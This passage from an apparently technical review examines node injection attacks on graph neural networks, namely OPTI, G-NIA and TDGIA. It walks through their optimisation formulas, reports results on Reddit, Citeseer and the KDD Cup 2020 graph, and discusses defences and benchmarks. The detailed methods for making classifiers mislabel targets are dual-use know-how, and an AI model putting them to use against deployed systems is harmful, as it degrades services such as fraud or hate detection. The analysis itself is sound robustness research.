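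The injected node also has more influence than a typical neighbour. In the example with four edges per node, an existing neighbour has an influence of 0.08 on the target, less than half that of an injected node with a single edge.

### OPTI: a fresh optimisation for every target

OPTI attacks one target at a time and uses a surrogate model with fixed weights. It starts with two lists of adjustable numbers, one number for each feature of the new node and one for each node it might connect to. It then proceeds as follows:

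1. Convert the two lists into features and edges that the budget allows.
2. Add the node to the graph and run the surrogate.
3. Calculate the loss, which is the target's score for its correct class minus its score for the highest-scoring wrong class.
4. Calculate how the loss changes with each number in the two lists, and adjust them all to lower it.
5. Repeat until the loss stops falling, then round the result to definite edges and, on graphs with binary features, definite words.

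AFGSM minimises the same kind of gap with a formula for the linearised GCN, whereas OPTI optimises against the full model in repeated small steps.

OPTI adjusts the injected node's features and edges together because the best choice of one depends on the other. Words that work well when the node attaches directly to the target may work badly when it attaches to one of the target's neighbours instead, since that neighbour might belong to a different class.

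### Gumbel-Top-k

Step 1 is difficult for edges and binary features because the attacker must pick a fixed number k of them, and a yes-or-no choice has no useful gradient. G²A2C, the reinforcement-learning attack, handles this by applying Gumbel-Softmax to each word separately. Tao and colleagues use an extension called Gumbel-Top-k, which picks exactly k options.

Each option i has a score zᵢ. The method draws a random number Uᵢ between 0 and 1 for every option and converts it into noise, Gᵢ = −log(−log Uᵢ). Each option then receives a share:

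pᵢ = exp((zᵢ + εGᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((zⱼ + εGⱼ)/τ)

The temperature τ sets how close the shares are to selecting a single edge, and ε sets the strength of the noise. Suppose three possible edges have scores of 2, 1.5 and 0. Without noise and with τ = 1, their shares are 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08, a mixture that no real node could have. With τ = 0.1, the shares become 0.99, 0.01 and 0.00. This is close to choosing only the first edge, but the formula is still smooth, so the attack can use its gradient.

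The noise makes the attack try other options. If the random draws are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.3, the noise adds 0.37, 2.25 and −0.19, and the second edge is chosen this time. In G-NIA, the noise shrinks during training, so the attack tries more options early on and gradually settles on its choices.

To pick k options, the method repeats the calculation k times, masking the options it has already picked, and adds up the results. The published formula masks an option by multiplying its score by zero, so that option could be picked again if all the others had negative scores. The code presumably excludes used options completely, as G²-SNIA does by setting their scores to minus infinity.

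### G-NIA: training once for all targets

OPTI starts from scratch for each new target. G-NIA instead trains a generator that can produce an injected node for any target in a single pass.

G-NIA's generator first chooses the injected node's features, using a small two-layer network. The network's input includes the surrogate's representation of the target and two columns of the surrogate's weights, one for the correct class and one for the wrong class that the surrogate ranks highest. For a two-layer GCN, these are columns of W = W₀W₁, and AFGSM compares the same two columns to decide which features to switch on.

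The network outputs one number per feature. For continuous features, G-NIA maps each number to between 0 and 1 and then rescales it to the range allowed on that graph. For binary features, it uses Gumbel-Top-k.

A second network chooses which nodes the new node connects to, from among the target and its immediate neighbours. It scores each candidate using the new node's features, as the surrogate would represent them, and the representations of the target, the candidate and the two classes. Gumbel-Top-k then picks the best candidates. The features therefore influence the choice of edges, and training backpropagates the loss through the edges to adjust the features.

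G-NIA trains on the same 64% of the graph's nodes as the victim model. Another 16% are used to decide when to stop training, and the remaining 20% are test targets. The generator needs the target's correct class as an input. An attacker who doesn't know it would have to rely on the surrogate model's prediction, which is wrong for about a fifth of the Citeseer nodes.

Once trained, G-NIA takes about 2.5 milliseconds per attack, about 470 times faster than OPTI's 1.17 seconds. But on the Reddit graph, a training pass over about 6,400 nodes would take at least 16 seconds if G-NIA handles them one at a time. Training stops only after 100 passes without improvement, which would take about 27 minutes at that rate, enough for OPTI to attack almost 1,400 targets. An attacker with only a few targets would finish sooner with OPTI.

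### Results when the attacker knows the victim model

OPTI made a GCN misclassify 100% of the targets on Reddit and 98.60% on ogbn-products by injecting one node with one edge. On Citeseer, the misclassification rate was 94.98% when the injected node could have up to 54 words and 86.97% when it was limited to the average of about 33.

G-NIA was limited to the average. The table shows the share of targets each victim model misclassified. "Real node" means that the attacker copied the features of an existing node from the wrong class to which the model gave the highest probability.

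| Victim and graph | Before the attack | Real node | AFGSM | G-NIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Reddit | 8.15% | 13.53% | 68.57% | 99.90% |
| GCN, ogbn-products | 21.01% | 31.82% | 85.76% | 98.76% |
| GCN, Citeseer | 22.04% | 27.80% | 84.60% | 85.55% |
| GAT, Reddit | 8.45% | 12.30% | 74.11% | 99.85% |
| GAT, ogbn-products | 24.34% | 33.18% | 80.28% | 93.23% |
| GAT, Citeseer | 21.09% | 24.41% | 57.11% | 73.70% |
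| APPNP, Reddit | 6.65% | 9.95% | 45.43% | 91.05% |
| APPNP, ogbn-products | 18.58% | 26.56% | 74.18% | 98.67% |
| APPNP, Citeseer | 19.91% | 22.80% | 41.47% | 41.47% |

On Reddit, G-NIA's attack on the GCN failed against only two of about 2,000 targets. Injecting a copy of a real node did little harm anywhere, so the attack's success depends on features that no ordinary node has.

Tao and colleagues presented OPTI as a way to find the upper limit of single-node attacks. G-NIA comes close to OPTI and slightly exceeds it on ogbn-products, with 98.76% against 98.60%. OPTI is therefore not a strict limit, because its gradient steps can settle on a suboptimal solution.

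The advantage of G-NIA and OPTI over AFGSM depends on the type of feature. On Citeseer, where features are binary, G-NIA beats AFGSM by four targets out of 422 when attacking the GCN, and OPTI beats it by ten. Chen and colleagues, who built G²-SNIA, later left G-NIA out of their comparison because AFGSM performed similarly on binary features.

On Reddit, G-NIA leads by 31 points, but the comparison probably handicaps AFGSM. To adapt AFGSM to continuous features, Tao and colleagues set every feature with a positive gradient to 1. *Adversarial Camouflage for Node Injection Attack on Graphs* (Tao, Cao and colleagues, 2022) gives the range of real feature values in the same Reddit graph as −22.89 to 80.85. If G-NIA could use even a quarter of that range, it had far stronger features available than AFGSM did. A fairer comparison would let AFGSM set each feature to the highest or lowest permitted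 value.

The results for APPNP on Citeseer are the weakest in the table. APPNP first classifies each node from its own features and then averages the predictions over many steps. Tao and colleagues suggest that G-NIA does poorly because it considers only the target and its immediate neighbours as places to attach. This seems doubtful, since a node attached further away would normally have less influence. G-NIA also reached 98.67% against the same model on ogbn-products, so the limited effect of 33 binary words is a more likely cause.

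### One node against three targets

In a further experiment, one injected node had to mislead three targets at once. The edge budget was three times the graph's average degree, capped at half the number of candidate nodes. Based on the average degrees that Tao and colleagues list, the budget was up to 11 edges on Reddit, 22 on ogbn-products and 13 on Citeseer.

This is difficult because a node's influence shrinks as it gains edges. Suppose each target has seven neighbours. In the linearised GCN, an injected node attached to one target has an influence of 0.14. If it has one edge to each of three targets that share no neighbours, its influence on each is 0.06. With 11 edges it falls to 0.02, unless the extra edges go to neighbours of the targets and create more paths to them. Gumbel-Top-k always uses the full edge budget, so G-NIA cannot leave out edges that weaken the attack. The adapted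 NIPA's single node raised the error rate on these groups by only ten percentage points on Reddit and lowered it on Citeseer.

### Transfer to unknown models

The results in the table assume that the attacker has the victim's weights. Tao and colleagues also built the attack on a surrogate GCN and used it against the other two models. The figures below are for GAT:

| Graph | Before the attack | AFGSM, built on a GCN | G-NIA, built on a GCN | G-NIA, built on the GAT itself |
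|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 8.45% | 45.83% | 94.60% | 99.85% |
| ogbn-products | 24.34% | 74.9% | 95.0% | 93.23% |
| Citeseer | 21.09% | 38.6% | 36.49% | 73.70% |

On Reddit and ogbn-products, the two graphs with continuous features, G-NIA works almost as well without knowing the victim model. On ogbn-products, it does slightly better when built on a different model. On Citeseer, its success rate halves, and the attack accounts for only about 15 percentage points of the remaining rate. AFGSM does slightly better than G-NIA there. The attack on APPNP is also strong on Reddit and ogbn-products but weak on Citeseer.

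A likely reason is that extreme continuous values can move a target far past the point where its class changes, so the attack still works if the victim's boundary is somewhere else. A limited number of binary words may move the target only just across the surrogate's boundary. In the experiments of Ju and colleagues, G-NIA's results on Pubmed, which has continuous features, also stayed steady when the victim changed, at 68.3% for a GCN, 68.8% for a GAT and 69.7% for APPNP.

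### How sampling changed the Reddit graph

The 99.90% on Reddit comes from a small sample of the graph. Tao and colleagues found it difficult to run some GNNs on graphs with more than 200,000 nodes, and Reddit has 232,965, so they drew 12,000 posts at random and kept the largest connected component, which has 10,004 posts.

Random sampling removes most of the edges. The full graph has 11.6 million edges, so an average post has about 100 neighbours. The sample includes one post in 20, so a post with 100 neighbours keeps about five. Tao and colleagues list an average degree of 3.7 for the sample.

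The real average degree is probably about 7. The 2022 paper by Tao and colleagues gives 7.35 for a Reddit graph of exactly the same size and 3.70 for ogbn-products, while the 2021 paper gives 3.7 for Reddit and 7.4 for ogbn-products. Some edge counts seem to include each edge once and others twice, once from each end, because one count for each graph is almost exactly double the other. For Reddit, Ju and colleagues list 37,014 edges and the 2022 paper lists 73,512. For ogbn-products, they list 77,656 and 38,872 respectively. Counted from both ends, both samples have an average degree of just over 7. Sampling alone would leave an average of about five, and keeping only the connected part should raise it, so 3.7 is too low.

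Even with the corrected figure, the sample has about a thirteenth as many edges per node as the full graph. A target with 7 neighbours is much easier to flip than one with 100. Suppose every existing node has the same number of edges and a score of +1 for the correct class. The table shows the influence of an injected node with one edge, according to the linearised GCN, and the score it needs to flip the target:

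| Edges per existing node | Influence of the injected node | Score needed to flip the target |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.192 | −4.9 |
| 7 | 0.144 | −6.8 |
| 37 | 0.060 | −16.8 |
| 100 | 0.036 | −28.0 |

A GCN is about four times as hard to attack when the target has 100 edges as when it has 7. The increase would be much larger for a model that takes the plain average of a node and its neighbours. With one round of averaging, the injected node would need a score below −8 for a target with 7 neighbours and below −101 for one with 100. The GCN's normalisation helps the attacker because it gives extra weight to neighbours with few edges, and a newly injected node with one edge has the fewest possible.

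The limits on a single node's features determine whether it could supply a score of −28. A range of −22.89 to 80.85 allows values far from typical ones if most real values lie close to zero. An attacker who could set hundreds of features to −20 or 20, the limits in the 2022 paper, might still succeed on the full graph, but would probably fail if limited to typical values. The closest test on a dense version of Reddit is the edge-only AFGSM experiment, where a GCN still had 57.2% accuracy after about 35 new nodes were added for an average target.

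### Single-node results on denser graphs

Ju and colleagues later ran G-NIA with one node and one edge on several graphs with more edges per node, using a surrogate GCN against a GCN. The table leaves out the three graphs whose baselines appear to come from the GAT experiment. Average degrees here count each edge from both ends:

| Graph | Features | Average degree | Errors before the attack | Errors under G-NIA |
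|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Binary | 4.0 | 18.4% | 24.3% |
| Amazon Photo | Binary | 31.1 | 17.8% | 25.2% |
| Amazon Computers | Binary | 35.7 | 24.4% | 34.4% |
| Pubmed | Continuous | 4.5 | 21.9% | 68.3% |
| Wiki-CS | Continuous | 36.9 | 21.3% | 81.1% |

G-NIA did more damage on denser graphs, whether the node features were binary or continuous. The result on Wiki-CS, a network of Wikipedia articles on computer science, is the best evidence that one injected node can be effective even when targets have dozens of neighbours. G²A2C did slightly better on that dataset.

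The graphs also differ in their number of classes and in how much labelled data the models had, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of degree. Average degree can also mislead, because many nodes in a typical network have far fewer edges than the average and remain easy targets. Breaking down success by target degree would show the effect more clearly.

The table also shows that G-NIA can be much weaker on binary features than its Citeseer result suggests. It added only 6 to 10 points on the three binary graphs, compared with 64 in the original experiment on Citeseer. The original generator had about 1,350 labelled nodes to train on, while the standard split of Cora has 140. The smaller training set may be part of the reason, though it explains less on the two Amazon graphs, where the training sets have roughly 800 and 1,400 nodes.

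The Twitter experiment of Finkelshtein and colleagues gives a second view of a dense graph, although their attacker changes an existing node. The model has to pick out hateful users in a network with an average degree of 45.6. The figures are a GCN's accuracy, with Pubmed as a sparse comparison:

| What the attacker changes | Pubmed (average degree 4.5) | Twitter (average degree 45.6) |
|---|---|---|
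| Nothing | 78.5% | 89.1% |
| Features of a random node within reach | 74.3% | 85.5% |
| Features of the target's neighbour with the fewest edges | 66.0% | 55.8% |
| Features of the target itself | 46.3% | 80.1% |
| One edge, chosen from the whole graph | 15.3% | 82.0% |

On Twitter, adding or removing one edge between existing nodes has little effect, as the averaging argument predicts. Changing the features of the target's least-connected neighbour is much more effective than changing the target's own. In the linearised GCN, the features of a target with 46 edges have a weight of about 0.02 in its own prediction, if its neighbours are equally well connected. The features of a neighbour whose only edge leads to the target have a weight of 0.05, and an injected node with the same single edge would have the same weight.

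The attacker also had more freedom with features on Twitter. Finkelshtein and colleagues say that they keep changes to continuous features below the average size of a non-zero feature. On Twitter that average is 0.0009, but the listed limit is 0.01, about eleven times as high. On Pubmed, the limit equals the average of 0.04. Part of the damage on Twitter may therefore come from the looser limit, and it is unclear how well an attack with one node would work on a dense graph if the node's features had to stay at ordinary values.

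## Choosing which nodes to connect to, and attacking unseen models

AFGSM, OPTI and G-NIA assume the attacker has already picked a target. An attacker who wants to lower accuracy across tens of thousands of nodes must also decide where a limited number of edges will do the most harm, usually without seeing the model. The 2020 KDD Cup posed this problem, and the best-known solution is TDGIA, which Zou and colleagues published in 2021.

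### The KDD Cup 2020 task

The organisers used a citation graph of 659,574 papers from the academic database AMiner. Each paper has 100 features representing the words of its title. The rules appear in *GIAAD*, a data release by THUDM, a research group at Tsinghua University. Teams received the labels of 609,574 papers, and the other 50,000 papers were the targets. An attacker could add up to 500 nodes, connect each one to at most 100 others, and give it features between −2 and 2. This range extends slightly beyond the feature values of any real paper and is wider than the range of −1 to 1 that Zou and colleagues used in their experiments.

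The attackers couldn't see the models, whose weights stayed fixed. Hundreds of teams took part. THUDM released 28 of the best attacks and the 12 best defences, and Zou and colleagues later ran every attack against every defence. The strongest attack, by the team u1234, lowered the defences' weighted accuracy by only 3.70 points. Only two other attacks lowered it by more than two points, and 21 of the 28 lowered it by between 1.0 and 1.6. The attack from the winning team, SPEIT, reduced accuracy by 1.25 points, so the team presumably won because of its defence.

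The three best defences lost even less. Their average accuracy was 70.02% on the clean graph and between 69.3% and 69.5% under 19 of the 28 attacks. These attacks came from 19 different teams, so their effects would likely have varied more if the injected features had influenced the predictions. The best defences probably removed or neutralised almost all the injected nodes and lost about half a point through some side effect that any attack triggers. According to THUDM, most of the 12 defences filter out suspicious nodes, such as those with more than 90 edges or with a feature above 0.4 in absolute value. Some also normalise the features or use only a sample of each node's neighbours.

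### Any model that uses the edges can be attacked

Zou and colleagues begin with a general result about which models an injection attack can affect. It needs three definitions:

- A model is permutation invariant if renumbering the nodes doesn't change any node's prediction.
- A model ignores structure if its predictions depend only on the features, so that rewiring the graph never changes them.
- A model is attackable by injection if some node gets one prediction in a graph G₁ and a different one in a larger graph G₂, where G₂ consists of G₁ plus extra nodes and their edges.

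Their lemma states that every permutation-invariant model that doesn't ignore structure is attackable by injection.

The proof starts from two graphs, G₁ and G₂, that have the same N nodes and the same features but different edges, and in which some node v gets different predictions. Such a pair exists if the model doesn't ignore structure. A larger graph then contains v once, a copy of the rest of G₁ and a copy of the rest of G₂. In this graph, v connects to each copy exactly as it did in the original, and there are no edges between the copies.

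Injecting N − 1 nodes into either G₁ or G₂ can produce this large graph. Since v's predictions in G₁ and G₂ differ, its prediction in the large graph must differ from at least one of them, so injection changes that prediction. The argument relies on permutation invariance because the two ways of building the large graph number its nodes differently.

The lemma gives almost no information about how much damage an attack can do. It guarantees only that the prediction can change for one node in one pair of graphs, and that pair may look nothing like a real network. The construction nearly doubles the size of the graph, so on the KDD Cup graph it would take 659,573 injected nodes, when the rules allowed 500. The lemma also covers defences that lost very little accuracy in the competition, such as deleting every node with more than 90 edges and classifying the rest with a GCN, because that model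 still uses the edges.

However, the injected nodes in the proof are copies of existing ones, features included, which is useful for an attacker because the change in the prediction doesn't depend on unusual features. In Tao and colleagues' tests, though, copied nodes did little harm.

### Scoring the weak nodes

TDGIA (Topological Defective Graph Injection Attack) chooses the injected nodes' edges before their features, so it has to estimate how vulnerable each target is without knowing those features.

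Write h(u) for the features of a neighbour u and w(u) for its weight. In one GNN layer, an injection changes the sum at a node v as follows:

change = Σ Δw(u) h(u) over old neighbours + Σ w(u) h(u) over injected nodes

The attacker can set h(u) for the injected nodes later, and for now wants w(u) to be as large as possible. Its size depends on the model. A GCN, leaving out self-edges, gives an edge between u and v the weight 1/√(deg(u)·deg(v)). An injected node that uses its full budget of d edges therefore has weight 1/√(d·deg(v)). A GraphSAGE model that averages over neighbours gives it the weight 1/deg(v), however many edges the injected node has. The attacker doesn't know which rule the victim uses, so Zou and colleagues combine them:

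λ_v = k₁/√(deg(v)·d) + k₂/deg(v)

They set k₁ to 0.9 and k₂ to 0.1. With d = 100, the scores are:

| Edges of the target | GCN part | Averaging part | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.100 | 0.190 |
| 2 | 0.064 | 0.050 | 0.114 |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.025 | 0.070 |
| 25 | 0.018 | 0.004 | 0.022 |
| 100 | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.010 |

A paper with one citation link scores almost nine times as high as a paper with 25.

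Like AFGSM's formula, λ uses the target's degree before the injection, which exaggerates how weak the least-connected nodes are. With self-edges and the new edge counted, the GCN weight is 0.057 for a target that started with one edge and 0.019 for one that started with 25, a ratio of three. The GCN part of λ gives a ratio of five. Both versions rank the targets in the same order, because both fall as the degree rises. If λ were the only criterion, any positive k₁ and k₂ would also give that order.

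The constants start to matter when TDGIA brings in the model's confidence. The attacker trains a surrogate, takes its predictions on the clean graph as the targets' labels, and calculates the probability p_v that the surrogate gives to that label. The final score is

μ_v = (α p_v + 1 − α) λ_v

with α = 0.33. The bracket runs from 0.67 for a node that the surrogate already gets wrong with certainty to 1 for a node it is sure about. Confidence can therefore change a score by a factor of at most 1.5. The step from one edge to two changes λ by a factor of 1.7, so with these settings a target with two edges can never outrank a target with one.

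### Several edges for the weakest targets

TDGIA injects its nodes in five batches, each with a fifth of the budget. In each batch, it connects the new nodes to the targets with the highest scores, optimises the new nodes' features, adds the nodes to the graph and recalculates the scores. AFGSM adds one node at a time, which Zou and colleagues found too slow for injecting hundreds of nodes into a large graph.

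On the KDD Cup graph, a batch has 100 injected nodes with 88 edges each, so it reaches 8,800 targets. If each of the five batches picked new targets, 44,000 of the 50,000 targets would end up with one injected neighbour each, much as if the edges had been spread evenly. TDGIA's advantage has to come from connecting to the same weak nodes in more than one batch.

Suppose λ uses each target's current degree. A target that starts with one edge has two after the first batch. Even if the surrogate now gives its label zero probability, its score is 0.67 × 0.114 = 0.076, higher than the 0.070 of an untouched target with four edges that the surrogate classifies with full confidence. After two more batches, the first target has four edges and a score of 0.047, while an untouched target with nine edges, about the average for this graph, scores at most 0.041. The first target can therefore receive four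 injected neighbours before an average one receives any.

Adding edges to a node that the surrogate already misclassifies pushes it further past the surrogate's decision boundary. This should help the attack transfer, since the hidden models may be more robust than the surrogate.

Zou and colleagues extend the one-layer derivation to deeper models by induction, assuming in the last step that each change in weight is much smaller than 1. This assumption is weakest for the nodes that TDGIA prefers. Under plain averaging with a self-edge, for example, an injected node takes a third of the total weight at a target that had one neighbour. The score is better treated as a rule of thumb, supported by the experiments, which did use deeper models.

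### Optimising the features

With the edges in place, the attacker adjusts the injected features to lower the surrogate's accuracy. The usual attack loss for a target is ln p_v, the logarithm of the probability of its label. Its slope is 1/p_v, which grows without limit as p_v approaches zero. Zou and colleagues argue that this makes the optimisation unstable, and they replace the loss with

L_v = max(r + ln p_v, 0)²

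where r = 4. Once p_v falls below e⁻⁴, or about 1.8%, the loss and its slope are both zero, and the attack leaves that node alone.

The exploding slope may not be the real problem. In a model that ends in softmax, the probability itself barely responds to the class score when p_v is small, and the two effects cancel. The slope of ln p_v with respect to the label's score is 1 − p_v, which never exceeds 1. The table compares the two losses:

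| Probability of the label | Slope of ln p, by probability | Slope of ln p, by class score | Slope of the smooth loss, by class score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 3.31 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 0.90 | 3.06 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.95 | 1.91 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 | 0 |

The old loss gives the largest gradients to nodes that the model already misclassifies. The smooth loss ignores those nodes and focuses on the ones between clearly correct and clearly misclassified. This makes better use of each injected node's features, which up to 88 targets share.

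A second change concerns the limits on features. The simple way to keep a feature between −1 and 1 is to clamp it, so that any higher value becomes 1. But a clamped feature has a slope of zero and stays stuck at the limit, even if a lower value later becomes better. TDGIA instead optimises an unrestricted number x and uses

feature = (max + min)/2 + (max − min)/2 × sin(x)

For limits of −1 and 1, this is sin(x). At x = 1.3, clamping gives 1 with a slope of 0, while the sine gives 0.96 with a slope of 0.27, so gradient updates can still change the feature.

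The attack runs 2,000 optimisation steps per batch, or 10,000 in total, which is as many as Zou and colleagues used to train each surrogate. Attacking a graph therefore takes roughly as much computation as training one model on it.

### Results against the competition defences

The main surrogate is a GCN with layer normalisation, a step that rescales each node's hidden values. Zou and colleagues built the attack on it and then tested the same injected nodes on the 12 competition defences. They did the same on ogbn-arxiv and Reddit with seven GNNs that they had trained themselves. The first row gives weighted accuracy before the attack, and the others give the loss in points:

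| Attack | KDD Cup | ogbn-arxiv | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the attack | 68.57% | 71.34% | 95.62% |
| u1234, best competition attack | 3.70 | – | – |
| SPEIT, released version | 2.44 | 2.71 | 1.63 |
| FGSM | 3.53 | 2.72 | 1.82 |
| AFGSM | 3.83 | 4.38 | 2.01 |
| TDGIA | 8.08 | 12.81 | 7.48 |

TDGIA lowered the weighted accuracy on the KDD Cup graph by 8.08 points, to 60.49%, more than twice the drop caused by the best submission. That is about 4,000 extra errors among 50,000 targets. The attack used 44,000 edges, or about eleven for each extra error. NIPA's smallest attack on Citeseer caused more than one error per edge, but it attacked a plain GCN with no defence.

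FGSM here connects the injected nodes to random targets and optimises their features with the ordinary loss. This simple method beat 27 of the 28 submissions. AFGSM did slightly better, though Zou and colleagues don't explain how they adapted its single-target formula to attack 50,000 targets.

Hindsight helped all three of these attacks. The competitors submitted their attacks without knowing what the defences would do, whereas Zou and colleagues had access to the defences and chose their limit of 88 edges per injected node to get past the filters. Zou had also helped to prepare the competition data, and Zheng, the second author, belonged to the winning team. FGSM's results suggest that this knowledge helped a good deal, but it can't explain TDGIA's lead over FGSM and AFGSM, which had the same limit.

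The filter on feature size is harder to account for, because a defence that deletes nodes with features above 0.4 should catch many nodes whose features can go up to 1. Zou and colleagues don't report how many of their nodes survived the filters. But the average accuracy of the three best defences fell from 70.02% to 64.49%, so injected nodes must have reached at least some of the strongest models.

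The tests on ogbn-arxiv and Reddit are less demanding tests of transfer, because the seven victim models include a GCN with the same design as the surrogate, trained from a different random start, and none of the seven has a filter. The Reddit result is still notable because the attack was run on the full graph, rather than the thinned-out sample used for G-NIA, and under strict limits on features. Zou and colleagues rescaled two features that originally ran up to 22,737, which left all features between −0.27 and 0.26, and limited the features of injected nodes to between −0.25 and 0.25.

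### What each part contributes

Ablations, which remove or replace one part of a method at a time, show that most of TDGIA's advantage comes from its choice of edges. Zou and colleagues report that their edge selection almost doubled the drop in weighted accuracy compared with placing edges at random or spreading them evenly, the usual strategy in the competition.

The smooth optimisation adds less, raising FGSM's damage from 3.53 to 4.14 points and AFGSM's from 3.83 to 4.09. FGSM with smooth optimisation differs from TDGIA mainly in its random edges, and the gap between its 4.14 points and TDGIA's 8.08 matches the reported doubling.

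They also built TDGIA on seven different surrogates and tested each version on the competition defences:

| Surrogate | Loss in weighted accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| GCN | 8.08 |
| APPNP | 6.81 |
| GIN | 6.42 |
| RobustGCN | 6.04 |
| SGCN, based on the linearised GCN | 5.69 |
| TAGCN | 5.67 |
| GraphSAGE | 4.87 |

The GCN was the best surrogate. Zou and colleagues suggest this is because most GNNs are variants of the GCN, and so resemble it more than they resemble each other. Another possible reason is that TDGIA's edge score gives 90% of its weight to the GCN's normalisation, so the edges suit a GCN surrogate better than a GraphSAGE one. An experiment with a different k₁ and k₂ for each surrogate would distinguish between the two explanations.

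Even the weakest surrogate did more damage than u1234. The choice of surrogate matters, but an attack built on a poor one still works, at least against these kinds of GNNs.

Larger budgets did far more damage. With 2,000 injected nodes, the accuracy of some of the models, including GraphSAGE and APPNP, fell below 10%. Those 2,000 nodes are equal to about 4% of the number of targets and 0.3% of all the nodes in the KDD Cup graph. Even on that graph, the tests used the seven GNNs that Zou and colleagues had trained and left out the competition defences. Nobody filtered the injected nodes, so the result applies to systems without such filtering.

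### The choice of defence decides the result

Most of the top competition attacks took more than 33 points off a plain GCN but less than four off the 12 selected defences. This difference is larger than that between any two attacks in the table above.

*Graph Adversarial Attacks and Defense* (2020), by one of the competing teams, reports the same contrast. The team's attack lowered a two-layer GCN's accuracy from 60% to 30%. The team's defence filtered and normalised the features, ran a GCN on the result and kept the most accurate and robust trained versions. When the team attacked this defence with its own fake nodes, 89% of the targets kept the same predicted label. This was a mild test, because the team had used its own attack data to select the defence.

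Normalisation helps because it removes the advantage of extreme values. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a node's hidden values and divides by their standard deviation. An injected node with the hidden values 30, −10 and −20 becomes 1.39, −0.46 and −0.93, and so does a node with the values 3, −1 and −2. The attacker can still choose the direction of the injected node's influence, but can no longer make it ten times as strong as a real neighbour's in the layers that follow. In the first layer, the raw features still enter the sum unless the defender normalises them too.

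The success of modification attacks also depends on the defence. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* tested attacks on Cora that changed one edge per target while the model's weights stayed fixed. The strongest attack made a GCN misclassify 32.1% of the targets, but it made GNNGuard, a GNN with a built-in defence, misclassify only 8.1%.

The results of NIPA, AFGSM and G-NIA therefore need qualifying, because the models they attacked had no such protection. Zou and colleagues don't report how much TDGIA lowers the performance of a plain GCN, so it can't be compared directly with those three attacks.

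### The Graph Robustness Benchmark

The KDD Cup comparison was useful because every attack was tested against every defence under the same rules. In *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (2021), Zheng, Zou and colleagues turned it into a permanent test, usually called GRB. The rules for injection attacks are in its code repository, THUDM's *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (2021). As in the KDD Cup, the attacks are black-box and happen after training, and the defender doesn't know the attack either. The models must also be inductive, so they don't see the validation and test nodes during training.

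The inductive rule is the main difference from the KDD Cup, where teams received a graph that included the 50,000 targets, with only their labels missing. A defender who knows the clean graph can in principle predict every target's class in advance, store the predictions and ignore whatever the attacker adds. Such a model would be perfectly robust but useless on new data. *EvA* (2025), a paper on modification attacks, makes the same objection to transductive tests, following earlier work by Gosch and colleagues. TDGIA's experiments share this weakness, since Zou and colleagues trained their seven GNNs on the whole original graph.

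Zheng and colleagues also divide the test nodes by degree. The Easy level, meaning easy to attack, contains nodes with few edges, Medium and Hard contain better-connected ones, and Full contains all three groups. The levels follow from the same calculation as λ. An attack like TDGIA can lower overall accuracy by causing errors on the most vulnerable nodes, and a single average would hide that well-connected nodes had kept their predictions. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* identifies this problem in work on targeted attacks. Researchers who pick targets by the model's confidence, as in Nettack's experiments, tend to include too few high-degree nodes, which makes their attacks look stronger.

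The datasets include revised versions of Cora and Citeseer and the KDD Cup graph. The repository's example runs TDGIA on the Cora version, adding 20 nodes with up to 20 edges each. This budget of 400 edges is smaller than the 680 of the 2018 fake-node attack on 100 targets. Features first go through the arctangent function, which compresses any value into a fixed range, and injected features must stay between −0.9 and 0.9, which rules out the oversized values that NIPA used.

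For the leaderboard, THUDM published the attacked graphs and the models' trained weights so anyone could repeat a result without retraining. Researchers could submit new attacks and defences through a form, and the team promised to check each one within a week.

The main lesson of the first round was that two general techniques made ordinary GNNs more robust to injection. Zheng and colleagues tested layer normalisation and adversarial training, in which the defender injects hostile nodes during training and teaches the model to classify correctly despite them. Neither technique needs a new type of GNN, so a paper that tests an attack only on a plain GCN leaves out protections that a defender could easily add.

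### How far the benchmark is still in use

By 2026, GRB was more a reference point than an active contest. The update log in THUDM's repository ends in November 2021. According to a record from December 2024, THUDM last changed the code in November 2023, and the repository had 91 stars, which is few for a benchmark.

*Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (2025) still uses GRB's versions of Cora and Citeseer, alongside the originals. Its scores appear to be accuracy after the attack as a share of accuracy before it, so 1 means no damage. TDGIA scored 0.997 against defended models on GRB's Cora at the smaller of two budgets, and 0.988 when combined with HAO, a method that keeps injected nodes similar to their neighbours. The paper's own attack, QUAGIA, scored 0.956. TDGIA's original tests were also against defended models, but with a different budget,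 graph and defences. The two results therefore don't contradict each other, but they show that the 8-point loss on the KDD Cup graph doesn't carry over to every defended model.

TDGIA has lasted better than AFGSM as a standard baseline. *GRAPHTEXTACK* (2025) and *Navigating the Black Box* (2025) both compare new attacks with it on graphs whose nodes contain text, such as book descriptions. *Backdoor or Manipulation?* (2025) uses TDGIA as the only injection attack in tests of a new defence. That paper describes TDGIA as adding labelled fake nodes, though the original attack happens after training.

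Some of these comparisons remove the most important part of TDGIA, its choice of which nodes to connect to. Lan and Yuan's 2026 tests give every attack one injected node and one edge for each target, so TDGIA cannot look for weak targets and its edge score has little or no effect. That leaves mostly the smooth optimisation, which added less than a point when Zou and colleagues applied it to other attacks. A low score in such a test is weak evidence about TDGIA as an attack on a whole graph.

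The newer *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* criticises GRB for leaving out targeted attacks, poisoning, and graphs in which connected nodes tend to belong to different classes. Its 453,000 experiments cover all three, but its attacks change existing nodes and edges, so it doesn't replace GRB for injection. *ZeroGAR* (2026) still lists GRB as the unified benchmark for injection attacks. It also describes newer evaluations of GNNs combined with large language models, where an attacker can alter the text as well as the edges. *ZeroGAR* itself tests models that classify graphs they have never trained on.

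PEANUT needs no surrogate model, and Kohli and Sikdar report that it matches or beats strong baselines under the same budget with much less computation. However, the attacker has to read the victim model's outputs, which the KDD Cup rules did not allow. Kohli and Sikdar leave improving the versions with discrete edges, the only kind a citation graph permits, to future work.

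## Whether injected nodes can be detected by their dissimilarity

Many of the KDD Cup defences looked for nodes with too many edges or unusually large features. A defender can also compare each node with its neighbours. Papers tend to cite papers on similar subjects, and products bought together tend to be similar. Researchers call this tendency homophily, and most GNNs depend on it, because averaging over neighbours helps only if the neighbours resemble the node.

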